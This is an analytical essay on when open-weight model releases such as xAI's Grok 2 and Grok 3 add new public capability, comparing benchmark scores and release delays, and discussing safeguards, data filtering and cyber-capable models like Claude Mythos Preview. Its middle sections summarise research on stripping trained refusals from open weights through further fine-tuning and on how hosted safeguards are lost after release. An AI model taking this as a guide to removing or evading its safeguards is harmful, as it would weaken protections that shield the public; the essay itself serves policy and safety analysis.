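xAI published the weights on 17 March 2024, after 135 days. The best open-weight model with an Epoch score at that point was Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral had published on 11 December 2023 and which scores 117.84. Meta's Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, scores 113.21. If Grok-1 was no better than Llama 2 70B, the public had the capability before xAI let anyone try Grok, and the weights came at least 243 days too late. If it was better than that but no better than Mixtral 8x7B, they came at least 97 days too late.

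If Grok-1 was better than Mixtral 8x7B, its release did give the public a new capability, though probably not for long. Mistral published the larger Mixtral 8x22B, which Epoch scores at 121.08 points, on 17 April, and Meta published Llama 3 70B, which scores 122.47, a day later. Grok-1 would therefore have brought the capability forward by about a month. The gain would have lasted longer only if Grok-1 scored above 122.47, which is more than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores (121.73). Even the month is uncertain, because Alibaba had published Qwen1.5-72B in February, and that model, which Epoch has not scored, may already have been as good as Grok-1.

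The MMLU and HumanEval scores that xAI announced in November 2023 don't settle whether Grok-1 gave the public a capability it lacked. For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve showing the result to expect from a model with a given score on its index, so in principle one could estimate Grok-1's index score from its benchmark results. But two results measured by xAI itself are weak evidence, and it isn't clear that they apply to the base model people downloaded. Mistral had also published a version of Mixtral 8x7B that was already trained to follow instructions. For someone who wanted a working chatbot, that version was more useful than the raw Grok-1, even if the two had the same underlying ability.

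### Grok 2

Epoch gave a score of 130.76 to the version of Grok-2 that xAI offered through its API in December 2024, and has no score for the August version. If xAI published an earlier and weaker version, the first open model to match it came out no later than the dates below.

| Open-weight model | Published | Score | Difference from Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 128.99 | −1.8 |
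| Phi-4 | 12 December 2024 | 131.02 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.03 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.71 | +9.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 12 July 2025 | 140.42 | +9.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B, July reasoning version | 25 July 2025 | 144.95 | +14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.55 | +9.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | By early August 2025 | No score | |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 138.75 | +8.0 |

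Meta published Llama 3.1 405B four weeks before Grok-2 was available, and it scores below Grok-2 by less than the margin of error. The first open-weight model to match Grok-2's score was Microsoft's Phi-4, which came out 114 days after Grok-2's launch and leads by 0.3 points. DeepSeek V3 came out two weeks after Phi-4 and leads by more. DeepSeek-R1 was the first to score clearly higher, with a likely range that starts at 137.6, while Grok-2's ends at 134.6. xAI published the Grok-2 weights on 23 August 2025, 254 days after Phi-4 and 215 days after DeepSeek-R1.

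By then several open-weight models were far ahead of Grok 2. Among the models released that July and August, those with scores beat it by 8 to 14 points. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so those models were ahead by roughly seven months to a year of frontier progress. Google's Gemma 3 27B had matched Grok 2 in March, scoring 131.05 points with a tenth of the parameters, so people could already get the same general ability from a model that was much easier to run.

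Artificial Analysis ranked that summer's open-weight models in the same order as Epoch. It scored Qwen 3 235B at 64 points, the May version of DeepSeek-R1 at 59, and gpt-oss-120b below both, according to a passage Willison (2025) quoted on 6 August.

Releasing the Grok-2 weights sooner under Musk's February formula would not have given the public a new capability. Even if xAI had released them on the day it launched Grok 3, 17 February 2025, they would have come 67 days after Phi-4 and 28 days after DeepSeek-R1.

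### Grok 3

Grok 3 scores 139.06. DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that scores 139.71, 28 days before Grok 3 launched, so L is −28 days. OpenAI's o1 was the first model to pass Grok 3's score, on 17 December 2024. DeepSeek followed with its open-weight model 34 days later, and xAI followed with a closed one 62 days after o1.

The two scores are only 0.65 points apart. R1 is also slightly ahead, 139.33 to 138.73, in the earlier edition of the index that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The two editions share much of their data, though, so their agreement is weak confirmation of R1's lead.

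Artificial Analysis' index gave a different result when Grok 3 came out. *Grok 3 Beta Catapults in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Provence, 2025), a post on an agency's blog, relayed scores of 66 for "Grok 3 Reasoning Beta" and 60 for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are second-hand but plausible. The two indexes probably tested Grok 3 in different modes. Epoch lists results for Grok-3 mini at several levels of reasoning effort but gives no such levels for Grok 3, so its score of 139.06 is probably for Grok 3 without its reasoning mode.

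It is hard to say when an open-weight model reached 66 on Artificial Analysis' scale. In August 2025 the firm gave 59 points to the improved May version of R1, fewer than the original had in February. The firm had presumably changed its tests in between, so scores from the two months can't be compared.

Grok 3 with reasoning has no score, but a generous assumption is that it was as good as Grok 4, which xAI launched almost five months later as its replacement. Kimi K2.5 passed Grok 4's score on 27 January 2026, 27 days before the date Musk had promised for the Grok 3 weights. Kimi K2.5 is also the first clear match for Grok 3's own score, because its likely range starts at 145.5 and Grok 3's ends at 143.6.

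If xAI had published Grok 3's weights when it promised to, they would have come 27 to 399 days too late to give the public a capability it lacked, depending on how good Grok 3 really was. If it published them on 29 November 2026, they would be 306 to 678 days too late.

| Release | D, in days | First match | L, in days | D − L | First clear match | D − L from clear match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
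| Grok-1, 17 March 2024 | 135 | Unknown, no score | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok 2, 23 August 2025 | 368 | Phi-4 | 114 | 254 | DeepSeek-R1 | 215 |
| Grok 3, if published 23 February 2026 | 371 | DeepSeek-R1 | −28 | 399 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 |
| Grok 3, if published 29 November 2026 | 650 | DeepSeek-R1 | −28 | 678 | Kimi K2.5 | 306 |

Grok 3 is also the only case in which following the February formula promptly might have made a difference. When Grok 4 launched on 9 July 2025, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index was the May version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 142.00. If Grok 3 with reasoning was better than that, publishing its weights that day would have given downloaders a more capable model than any they had. It would have kept that lead for only 16 days if it scored no higher than the July version of Qwen 3, and for as long as 202 days if it was as good as Grok 4.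 By Epoch's actual score for Grok 3, an open-weight model at least as good had already been available for 170 days.

### Particular skills and second sources

An index score is an average, so two models with the same score can differ widely on a single skill. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third on the company's general index in July 2026 with 57 points, one ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Yet in the British and American AI institutes' Chrome test, it produced none of the working attacks that the best American models did. If an American developer had then published the weights of a model that matched Kimi K3 on the general index but could write such attacks, comparing index scores would not have shown that the release gave downloaders a dangerous new ability.

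Finding out whether a model has an advantage hidden by its average score requires testing each important skill separately. Grok 2 seems unlikely to have one, because it would have to beat models that scored 8 to 14 points higher on average. A hidden advantage is more plausible for Grok 3. Epoch estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train it, a hundred times as many as DeepSeek used for R1. Because the two models reached the same average with such different amounts of computation, they may well have different strengths. For example, Grok 3 might know more obscure facts, while R1 might be better at long chains of reasoning. This is speculation, which outsiders could check more thoroughly if they had the weights.

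A second source of the same capability can also be useful, because a company that builds on one open-weight model may want a fallback if that model develops a fault or a legal problem. Grok 2 was a poor second source, though, because of its restrictive licence. Epoch classes Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1 as open-weight models with unrestricted use, and all of them score higher than Grok 2.

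The developer's nationality matters to some buyers, such as government contractors that can't use Chinese models. Counting only American open-weight models doesn't change the result for Grok 2, because its match, Phi-4, was made by Microsoft. Grok 3's first American match is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published on 5 August 2025. This raises Grok 3's L from −28 days to 169, and weights published on the promised date would have been 202 days late instead of 399.

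### If a leading developer did the same

The results for Grok 2 and Grok 3 come from long delays and from models that open-weight developers matched quickly. A developer that leads the field and publishes after a short delay would get the opposite result. GPT-5 shows by how much. It topped Epoch's index for 61 days after its launch, so b = 0. In the June 2026 edition the first open-weight model to match it is GLM-5.1, with 150.67 points, which makes L 243 days. (In the May edition the match came 13 days later, because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests.)

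If OpenAI had promised to publish GPT-5's weights when the next generation came out, what the public gained would have depended on which release counted as the next generation.

| OpenAI publishes GPT-5's weights | Date | D, in days | D − L |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it launches GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | −145 |
| When it launches GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 | −117 |
| When it launches GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 210 | −33 |
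| When it launches GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 259 | +16 |
| One year after launch, about xAI's delay for Grok 2 | 7 August 2026 | 365 | +122 |

If GPT-5.2 had counted as GPT-5's successor, the public could have downloaded a model of GPT-5's quality almost four months earlier than it did. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-5.5, releasing GPT-5's weights would have added nothing, because a downloadable model of that quality had come out 16 days before. Releasing them when GPT-5.1 launched would have helped downloaders most and cost OpenAI most. GPT-5.1 scores 149.84, marginally below GPT-5, so OpenAI would have been giving away a model as good as the one it had just started selling.

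OpenAI would also have had to make the promise without knowing L, because nobody could tell in December 2025 that an open-weight match for GPT-5 was still 117 days away. A developer that fixes its delay in advance has to guess how fast its rivals will move, unless its model is already behind an open-weight one at launch, as Grok 3 was on Epoch's figures.

xAI was close to a leader's position with Grok 4, which was about a point behind the best model on Epoch's index, OpenAI's o3-pro, when it launched. If xAI had published the Grok 4 weights when it released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, it would have brought the capability forward by 71 days. If it had waited for Grok 4.20 on 17 February 2026, it would have been 21 days late.

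The margin was probably smaller for Grok 4.5. xAI launched it on 8 July 2026 with 54 points on Artificial Analysis' index, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3, with 57, eight days later. Moonshot published the K3 weights soon afterwards, so the public probably had open weights that scored higher than Grok 4.5 within weeks of its launch. xAI replaced Grok 4.5 after five weeks, and publishing its weights even then might have been too late to give the public a new capability.

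A leading model's weights could stay useful much longer to buyers who will use only American models. In the June 2026 table, gpt-oss-120b had the highest score of any American open-weight model, 140.55, though Epoch had not yet scored Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. GPT-5 scored more than nine points higher than gpt-oss-120b. If OpenAI had published GPT-5's weights in August 2026, a year after launch, they would have given users of Chinese models no new capability on average, but they might have been the best weights an American defence contractor could download.

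## What can be done with old weights once they are public

The comparisons for Grok 2 and Grok 3 use each model as it stood when xAI stopped training it. But as long as copies exist, people who have the weights can train the model further, connect it to new tools or remove its refusals.

### Copies that nobody can recall

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of safeguards for open-weight models, begins with a warning from the International AI Safety Report that once the public can download weights, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

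xAI can revoke its licence for Grok 2, and Hugging Face could take down xAI's page and the versions that users have made from the model. But xAI doesn't know who holds copies, and those copies would still work, because a model doesn't need to contact its developer in order to run.

The same applies to anything a model has memorised. In a data disclosure attached to its risk framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) said that it trains its models, except Grok-1, partly on user data and that the training data may incidentally include personal information. If Grok started reciting somebody's home address, xAI could block the answer on its own service but not in the copies of Grok 2 that others have downloaded.

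A developer therefore has more to lose from publishing too early than too late, because it cannot take back published weights. The harm from publishing a dangerous model usually fades as people switch to better open-weight models, but nobody can know on release day how long that will take. A developer should therefore want stronger evidence of safety before it publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model through an API.

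### How much an old model can improve

Pre-training usually takes most of the computation that goes into a model, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result for free. The remaining step is post-training, where developers have made large gains since late 2024. DeepSeek trained V3's base model to reason at length and published the result as R1, 25 days after V3. R1 scores nearly seven points higher than V3 on Epoch AI's index, equal to nearly six months of progress at the frontier.

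xAI may have done something similar. According to its data disclosure, training of both Grok 3 and Grok 4 began around September 2024, which would make sense if Grok 4 came from the same pre-training run with much more training on top. Grok 4 scores eight points higher than Grok 3, though Epoch probably tested Grok 3 without its reasoning mode. Mistral's Large 4 also improved sharply during its last three weeks of reinforcement learning.

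These were all developers working on their own models, with the original data and plenty of computing power. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), examines what an outsider could do. Before the company published gpt-oss-120b, they tried to make it as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not have trained a model of that quality from scratch.

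The model's biology scores rose substantially because it had stopped refusing, become better at using a web browser, and learned some biology. Its hacking scores barely moved. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and on simulated computer networks every version of the model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. The team tried several other ways to improve its performance, and none added more than four percentage points. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. For example, the model misjudged how long commands would take, or gave up too soon on approaches that were working. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, so a short period of hacking training added little.

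An older model has probably had less post-training, so an outsider has more to gain from adding more. Grok-1's weights have had none. xAI began training Grok 2 around February 2024 and was using it by the end of that year, when reasoning models had only just appeared.

Someone with the Grok 2 weights could also fine-tune them on the answers of a model released two years later. The Grok 2 licence allows this, though the newer model's terms might not. xAI guards against this kind of copying, and has said in every version of its risk framework since August 2025 that distilling a model's written-out reasoning is "highly effective" for reproducing advanced capabilities cheaply.

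Few people are likely to try to improve Grok 2, however much room for improvement it has. If it gained as much as DeepSeek's base model did between V3 and R1, it would score about 137, still below R1 and the leading open-weight models of summer 2025, which anyone can also improve. The possibility of later improvement is therefore a weak reason to worry about a model that open-weight rivals already outperform, though it is a good reason to worry about open weights in general.

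Epoch estimates that xAI used far more computation on Grok 3 than DeepSeek used on R1, and xAI's methods for training a model to reason were new at the time. Grok 3 could have considerable ability that its published scores don't show, so comparing the two models as they stood in early 2025 may understate how useful the Grok 3 weights would be to someone who knew how to train them further.

### Which protections travel with the weights

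On 20 August 2025, three days before the Grok 2.5 weights came out, xAI (2025) published a risk management framework that lists its safeguards. Only one of them, training the models to decline harmful requests, is in the weights. The others are a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), filters on what users type and what the model answers, monitoring for signs of trouble, and the option of closing accounts or shutting the system down in an emergency.

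| Protection | Where it works | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, account bans, shutdown | Developer's servers | Lost |
| Access for approved users only | Developer's servers | Lost |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer's servers | Lost, unless downloaders add their own |
| System prompt | Sent with each request | Downloaders write their own |
| Trained refusals | Weights | Present at first, but removable |
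| Dangerous knowledge left out of the training data | Weights | Mostly survives further training, at least in a small model |

For biology and chemistry, xAI relies heavily on filters that people who download the weights don't get. With help from outside specialists, it listed the critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, and its filters check conversations for those topics and interrupt with a short refusal. It had no such filter list for cyberattacks and relied on what it calls its basic refusal policy, which means training and the system prompt.

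Account bans do catch people. In its comment to NTIA during the agency's 2024 inquiry, OpenAI described stopping hostile groups that had been using its models to help with hacking. It said it could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the groups would have run the model on their own machines and never dealt with OpenAI at all. OpenAI makes its living from hosted models, so it had a reason to say this, but the reasoning is hard to fault. (A banned group can of course move to somebody else's open-weight model, and the ban does nothing about that.)

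Trained refusals are the only safeguard on xAI's list that comes with the downloaded weights, and they are weak. Wallace and colleagues found that further training could bring gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while leaving its general ability intact. On one test of long answers about biological threats, the published model scored zero because it always refused, but after the team's training it scored higher than human experts, who scored 20%.

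Research from 2023 helps explain why refusals are so easy to remove. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It tends to add a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more training brings back the abilities it hid. A model that refuses generally still has the knowledge it refuses to share.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, and several teams have found that even training on harmless data weakens safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues found that a seemingly strong safeguard added after pre-training quickly stopped working when they trained their test models further on ordinary encyclopedia text. So a law firm that adapts Grok 2 to its contracts could unintentionally make the model less careful.

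Removing refusals can serve a legitimate purpose. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions it avoided because of Chinese censorship, and published the new version. A developer that makes refusals hard to remove also makes such corrections harder.

### Choices that come before training

If a model never learns something dangerous, removing its safeguards cannot bring that knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on a filtered version of the same text. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version passed some of the suspicious documents to a small classifier, which let the harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% of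 the computation used for training.

The filtered models did as well as the others on tests of unrelated knowledge. They did much worse on dangerous biology, and no better than chance on one form of the test in which a model can't compare the possible answers. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood this training, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

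This result has several limitations. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker with the budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined could go much further. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, against 269.5 billion in Grok 2, and were trained on 550 billion tokens, where xAI uses trillions or tens of trillions. The tests were mostly multiple choice and measured factual knowledge, not laboratory ability. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a document it is given, and none of the defences in the study survived an attack that combined extra training with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out, though, that someone who already has the right document may not need much help from a model.

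Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful material, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still scored about the same on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Together, the studies suggest that a developer has to remove nearly everything on a subject to keep a model from learning it. That may be feasible for a narrow field such as the handling of dangerous pathogens. It looks much harder for hacking, because good programmers know most of what hackers know.

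Developers have to filter training data before pre-training. A developer that decides to filter afterwards must train a new model at full cost, and so is no longer publishing the old one. After pre-training, the most a developer can do before release is add more safety training, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2. Safeguards of this kind have held up badly in these experiments.

This is why a model built for API use makes a poor candidate for later publication. Its developer can afford to leave dangerous knowledge in, because filters and account checks stand between that knowledge and the public. It may even want the knowledge there. xAI says it may let vetted users, such as safety auditors and large companies under contract, get answers that it refuses to everybody else, and a model can only give those answers if it has learned them. Publishing the weights removes the checks and leaves the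 knowledge. (A developer isn't forced into this. GPT-4o was a hosted model and OpenAI filtered its data anyway.)

According to xAI's disclosure, the company had been training Grok 2 for a year and Grok 3 for about five months when Musk announced his general approach to old models in February 2025. Unless the company was already planning to publish them, it chose the training data for both with a hosted service in mind. The disclosure mentions cleaning and processing the data but not removing dangerous subjects.

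### What OpenAI tested before publishing, and what xAI published

OpenAI used the results from its simulated attacker to decide whether to release gpt-oss. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), two of the questions it asked were whether an attacker could train the model up to the level the company calls High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. A model at the High level could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

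On the first question, OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either biology or hacking, even after training with the company's best methods. On nearly all of the internal tests, the tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found in further tests that it was about level with o3 on average. On the second question, OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training, so the comparison, if anything, overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

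OpenAI tested a model it wanted to publish and judged the results on a scale it had written. Its researchers also list gaps, such as small training sets and no examples of previously unknown software flaws. Still, other people can read what the company did and dispute it. xAI published no safety tests with Grok 2, only instructions for running the model.

xAI could have made a decent case without tests, because several open-weight models were by then well ahead of Grok 2 and the release could hardly have advanced what open models could do. That argument has a weakness, which Wallace and colleagues point out. If every developer compares its model only with what is already available, a long series of small steps can carry open models to a dangerous level with no single release that anyone would have stopped. They recommend looking at a model's absolute ability as well.

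### xAI's rules on releasing weights

xAI has written four versions of its risk framework, and none contains a rule about publishing weights.

The draft policy of February 2025 applied only to future models "not currently in development" (xAI, 2025). That excluded Grok 2 and Grok 3, and presumably Grok 4, if xAI had been training it since the previous September. Most of the thresholds were "X%" placeholders with a suggested figure in brackets. xAI said it would publish an update within three months, but took six.

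The August version set specific thresholds. xAI would accept a system for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of lying under pressure. The first threshold is of little use for judging a download because it applies to a deployed system, including its filters. Grok 2 might pass with the filters and fail without them, and xAI has not published a figure for either case. In the same document, published three days before Grok 2 became available to download, xAI described measures to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information.

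*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong at the time, argued that the framework would reduce risk very little and suggested that xAI wasn't thinking seriously about catastrophes. It also noted that xAI had only just published its first model card. By then, Grok 2 had been in public use for a year.

The December version added encryption of weights and other controls against theft. The latest version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, comes closest to addressing the publication of weights (xAI, 2026). In it, xAI says that its safety measures take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy", and it lists "downstream modifiers", people who adapt its models, among those who might report a problem. It also promises to make a model available only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Read broadly, that promise would cover the publication of Grok 3. But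 xAI doesn't say how it would judge a model that will lose its filters when published, and most of the remedies it lists, such as revoking accounts, depend on xAI still running the model.

In August and December 2025, xAI wrote that its models were below the hacking ability of a human professional. But by June 2026 it was writing that frontier models equipped with the right tools could give meaningful help in developing and carrying out attacks. That doesn't describe Grok 3, which was sixteen months old by then, but if xAI keeps to Musk's general approach, the missing rule will matter more for the models that come up for publication after it.

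### What a year of public use reveals

The best argument for releasing old models instead of new ones is that the public has already tested the old ones. By August 2025, people had been using Grok 2 for a year, trying to trick it and complaining when it misbehaved. Any dangerous ability that was easy to find would probably be known by then. xAI makes a similar argument for its hosted models, saying that Grok's public replies on X help the company find risks faster because anyone can see them and object.

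This is a fair point, but it has limits, which xAI partly concedes. xAI notes that most AI use is private, so outsiders see less of what goes wrong than they would on a social network. People who ask for help with a weapon, for example, don't do it in a public thread. Public use also tests the whole service, including its filters and system prompt, and many faults and fixes are in those parts rather than in the weights. For example, xAI corrected Grok's wrong ballot deadlines in 2024 by changing the service, so somebody running the weights at home doesn't get the fix.

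Waiting to publish a model's weights gives the developer a chance to test the model better. If xAI had run its own imitation attack on Grok 2 just before publication, it could have used training methods and tools developed in the year after launch. It would have learned more about what downloaders could do with the model than any test in August 2024 could have shown. Such a test cannot cover methods that people will invent later, but the gap between the test and those methods is smaller for an older model.

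With the weights, researchers can look for faults without anyone's permission and without a filter hiding them. They can measure how easy it is to remove the model's refusals, or find out which political opinions come from the model and which from xAI's instructions. Open weights also help safety research indirectly. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, to compile the list of terms for their training-data filter, and they published their own models so that others could study the effect of leaving data out.

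Grok 2 is poorly suited to this work because it needs a lot of hardware, lacks a public base model and has a restrictive licence. xAI could still use any fault found in it to improve the next Grok.

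## What a delay gives defenders, and how laws treat it

A release delay can also help people who never download a model. Software makers, banks and hospitals can use the time to prepare for what criminals will be able to do once they can use a capability cheaply and privately. Waiting may therefore be worthwhile even when everyone expects the capability to spread.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when a few companies have a capability that bad actors don't yet have. The buffer lets defenders see what is coming.

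Toner's argument starts from the falling cost of reproducing any given level of performance. A gaming chip can often handle a task that needed a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier. A government can monitor the most advanced models by watching the few companies with the biggest clusters. Stopping anyone from engineering smallpox in a garage is harder, because it means keeping one fixed capability out of everyone's hands while more people can afford it each year. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

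Toner concludes that governments can't block such capabilities forever and should use the buffer to prepare. They could help power and water companies rework their security, for example, or screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. They can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or by delaying wide access for a limited time. She thinks the existing lag between closed models and their open equivalents is valuable for this reason.

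Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. People can do this by making harmful use less likely, defending against it, or limiting the damage afterwards. For hacking, that could mean prosecuting people who sell attacks, repairing software, and keeping manual controls at a waterworks.

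On this view, a delay helps only through the work people finish during it. Toner also warns that people may not finish that work in time if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive at once. A new technique could even make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic created such a buffer on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. Willison (2026) reported that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The first partners included AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Apple and Cisco, according to SoftwareReviews' *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. Anthropic later put their number at about 50.

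By launch, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software, and 99% of them were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let attackers crash machines over the internet. Developers have since fixed it.

Forty-five days after the launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

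Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was much slower to improve. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

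If the reviewers' confirmation rate holds for the rest, the scanned projects contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Fixing them all within a year would take about 325 patches a month. Even if all 75 patches counted so far came after the launch, that was only 50 a month. The rate probably rose later, since Anthropic normally allows 90 days for a fix and was still early in that period. But too few people were available to check the flaws and write patches, so more staff would have helped much more than a longer delay. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

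Anthropic reported these figures about a model it sells. Mozilla's fixes are stronger evidence, because a browser maker has little reason to invent hundreds of flaws in its own product.

On 2 June the company admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and programmers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. On that estimate, the programme had reached a small fraction of those who would need access.

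### How close open models came

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 also completed it once, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

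But K3 had failed the Chrome test. The next strong candidate was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in mid-August and gave first to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). So a company can create a short buffer before it publishes a model's weights. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models.

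Open models have come closest at finding flaws. In a November test by the Israeli firm A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws testers had planted in web applications, more than any of the five closed models tested. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. But the closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so Mythos was not among them, and the test used A Security's own attack software (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*).

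The best evidence therefore suggests that the buffer lasted a few months for simple flaw-finding and longer for writing sophisticated attacks, where it may not have ended by early December. Meanwhile, the closed models kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, these two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run, although the network's designers had not planted a route in.

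### A twelve-month delay

Had Anthropic copied the delay that xAI applied to Grok 2, it would publish the Mythos Preview weights around 7 April 2027. Researchers often measure progress by the length of task a model can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, roughly the pace AISI and Anthropic estimated in 2026, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

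2^(t/4)

In twelve months, the length of the tasks that models can handle would double three times. By the time the public could download a model that handles one-hour tasks, its developer would have one that handles eight-hour tasks, and defenders with access to the newer model would have an advantage.

That advantage stays at a factor of eight, but the published models keep getting better. A year after releasing the one-hour model, the company publishes the eight-hour one, and a year later the 64-hour one. Every capability is published on schedule, however dangerous, and defenders get twelve months to prepare for each. That may be more than enough time to repair a browser but far too little to replace a power grid's control systems. Task length is also a poor measure of danger, because hacking ability can jump in a single release, as it did in April 2026.

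By April 2027, defenders would have had a year to fix the flaws Mythos Preview found. The model could still find flaws in unscanned software and on devices that nobody updates, and an attacker with a private copy could search cheaply. AISI estimated that one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

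The danger this would add depends on other developers. Anthropic forecasts that other companies will reach the Mythos class between December 2026 and June 2027, so the release could come four months after the earliest of them or two months before the latest. Those companies might also keep their weights private. Anthropic would have had to promise the date in April 2026, without knowing when other companies would reach that class or whether they would publish their weights.

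Musk's original rule would have been worse for defenders. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. If that model counted as the successor, the public could have downloaded Mythos Preview after about two months, only weeks after open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws reported to them.

### Waiting for a capability instead of a date

A rule could instead allow publication only once the model's most dangerous skill would give attackers little advantage. For example, the developer could wait until another open-weight model matched that skill, or until defenders had repaired an agreed share of the known flaws. Grok 2 would probably have passed easily in August 2025, while the Mythos Preview weights would have stayed private. A model without dangerous skills wouldn't have to wait, so developers could release harmless models much sooner than xAI does.

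The main problem is measuring what a model can do. AISI and its partners took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy network, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". A developer can much more easily show that a model has a dangerous skill than that the model lacks one, so any such rule needs a safety margin.

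A rule based on matching other models would also keep dangerous skills unpublished indefinitely if every company followed it, because none could be the first to publish them. The buffer would last until one company broke the rule.

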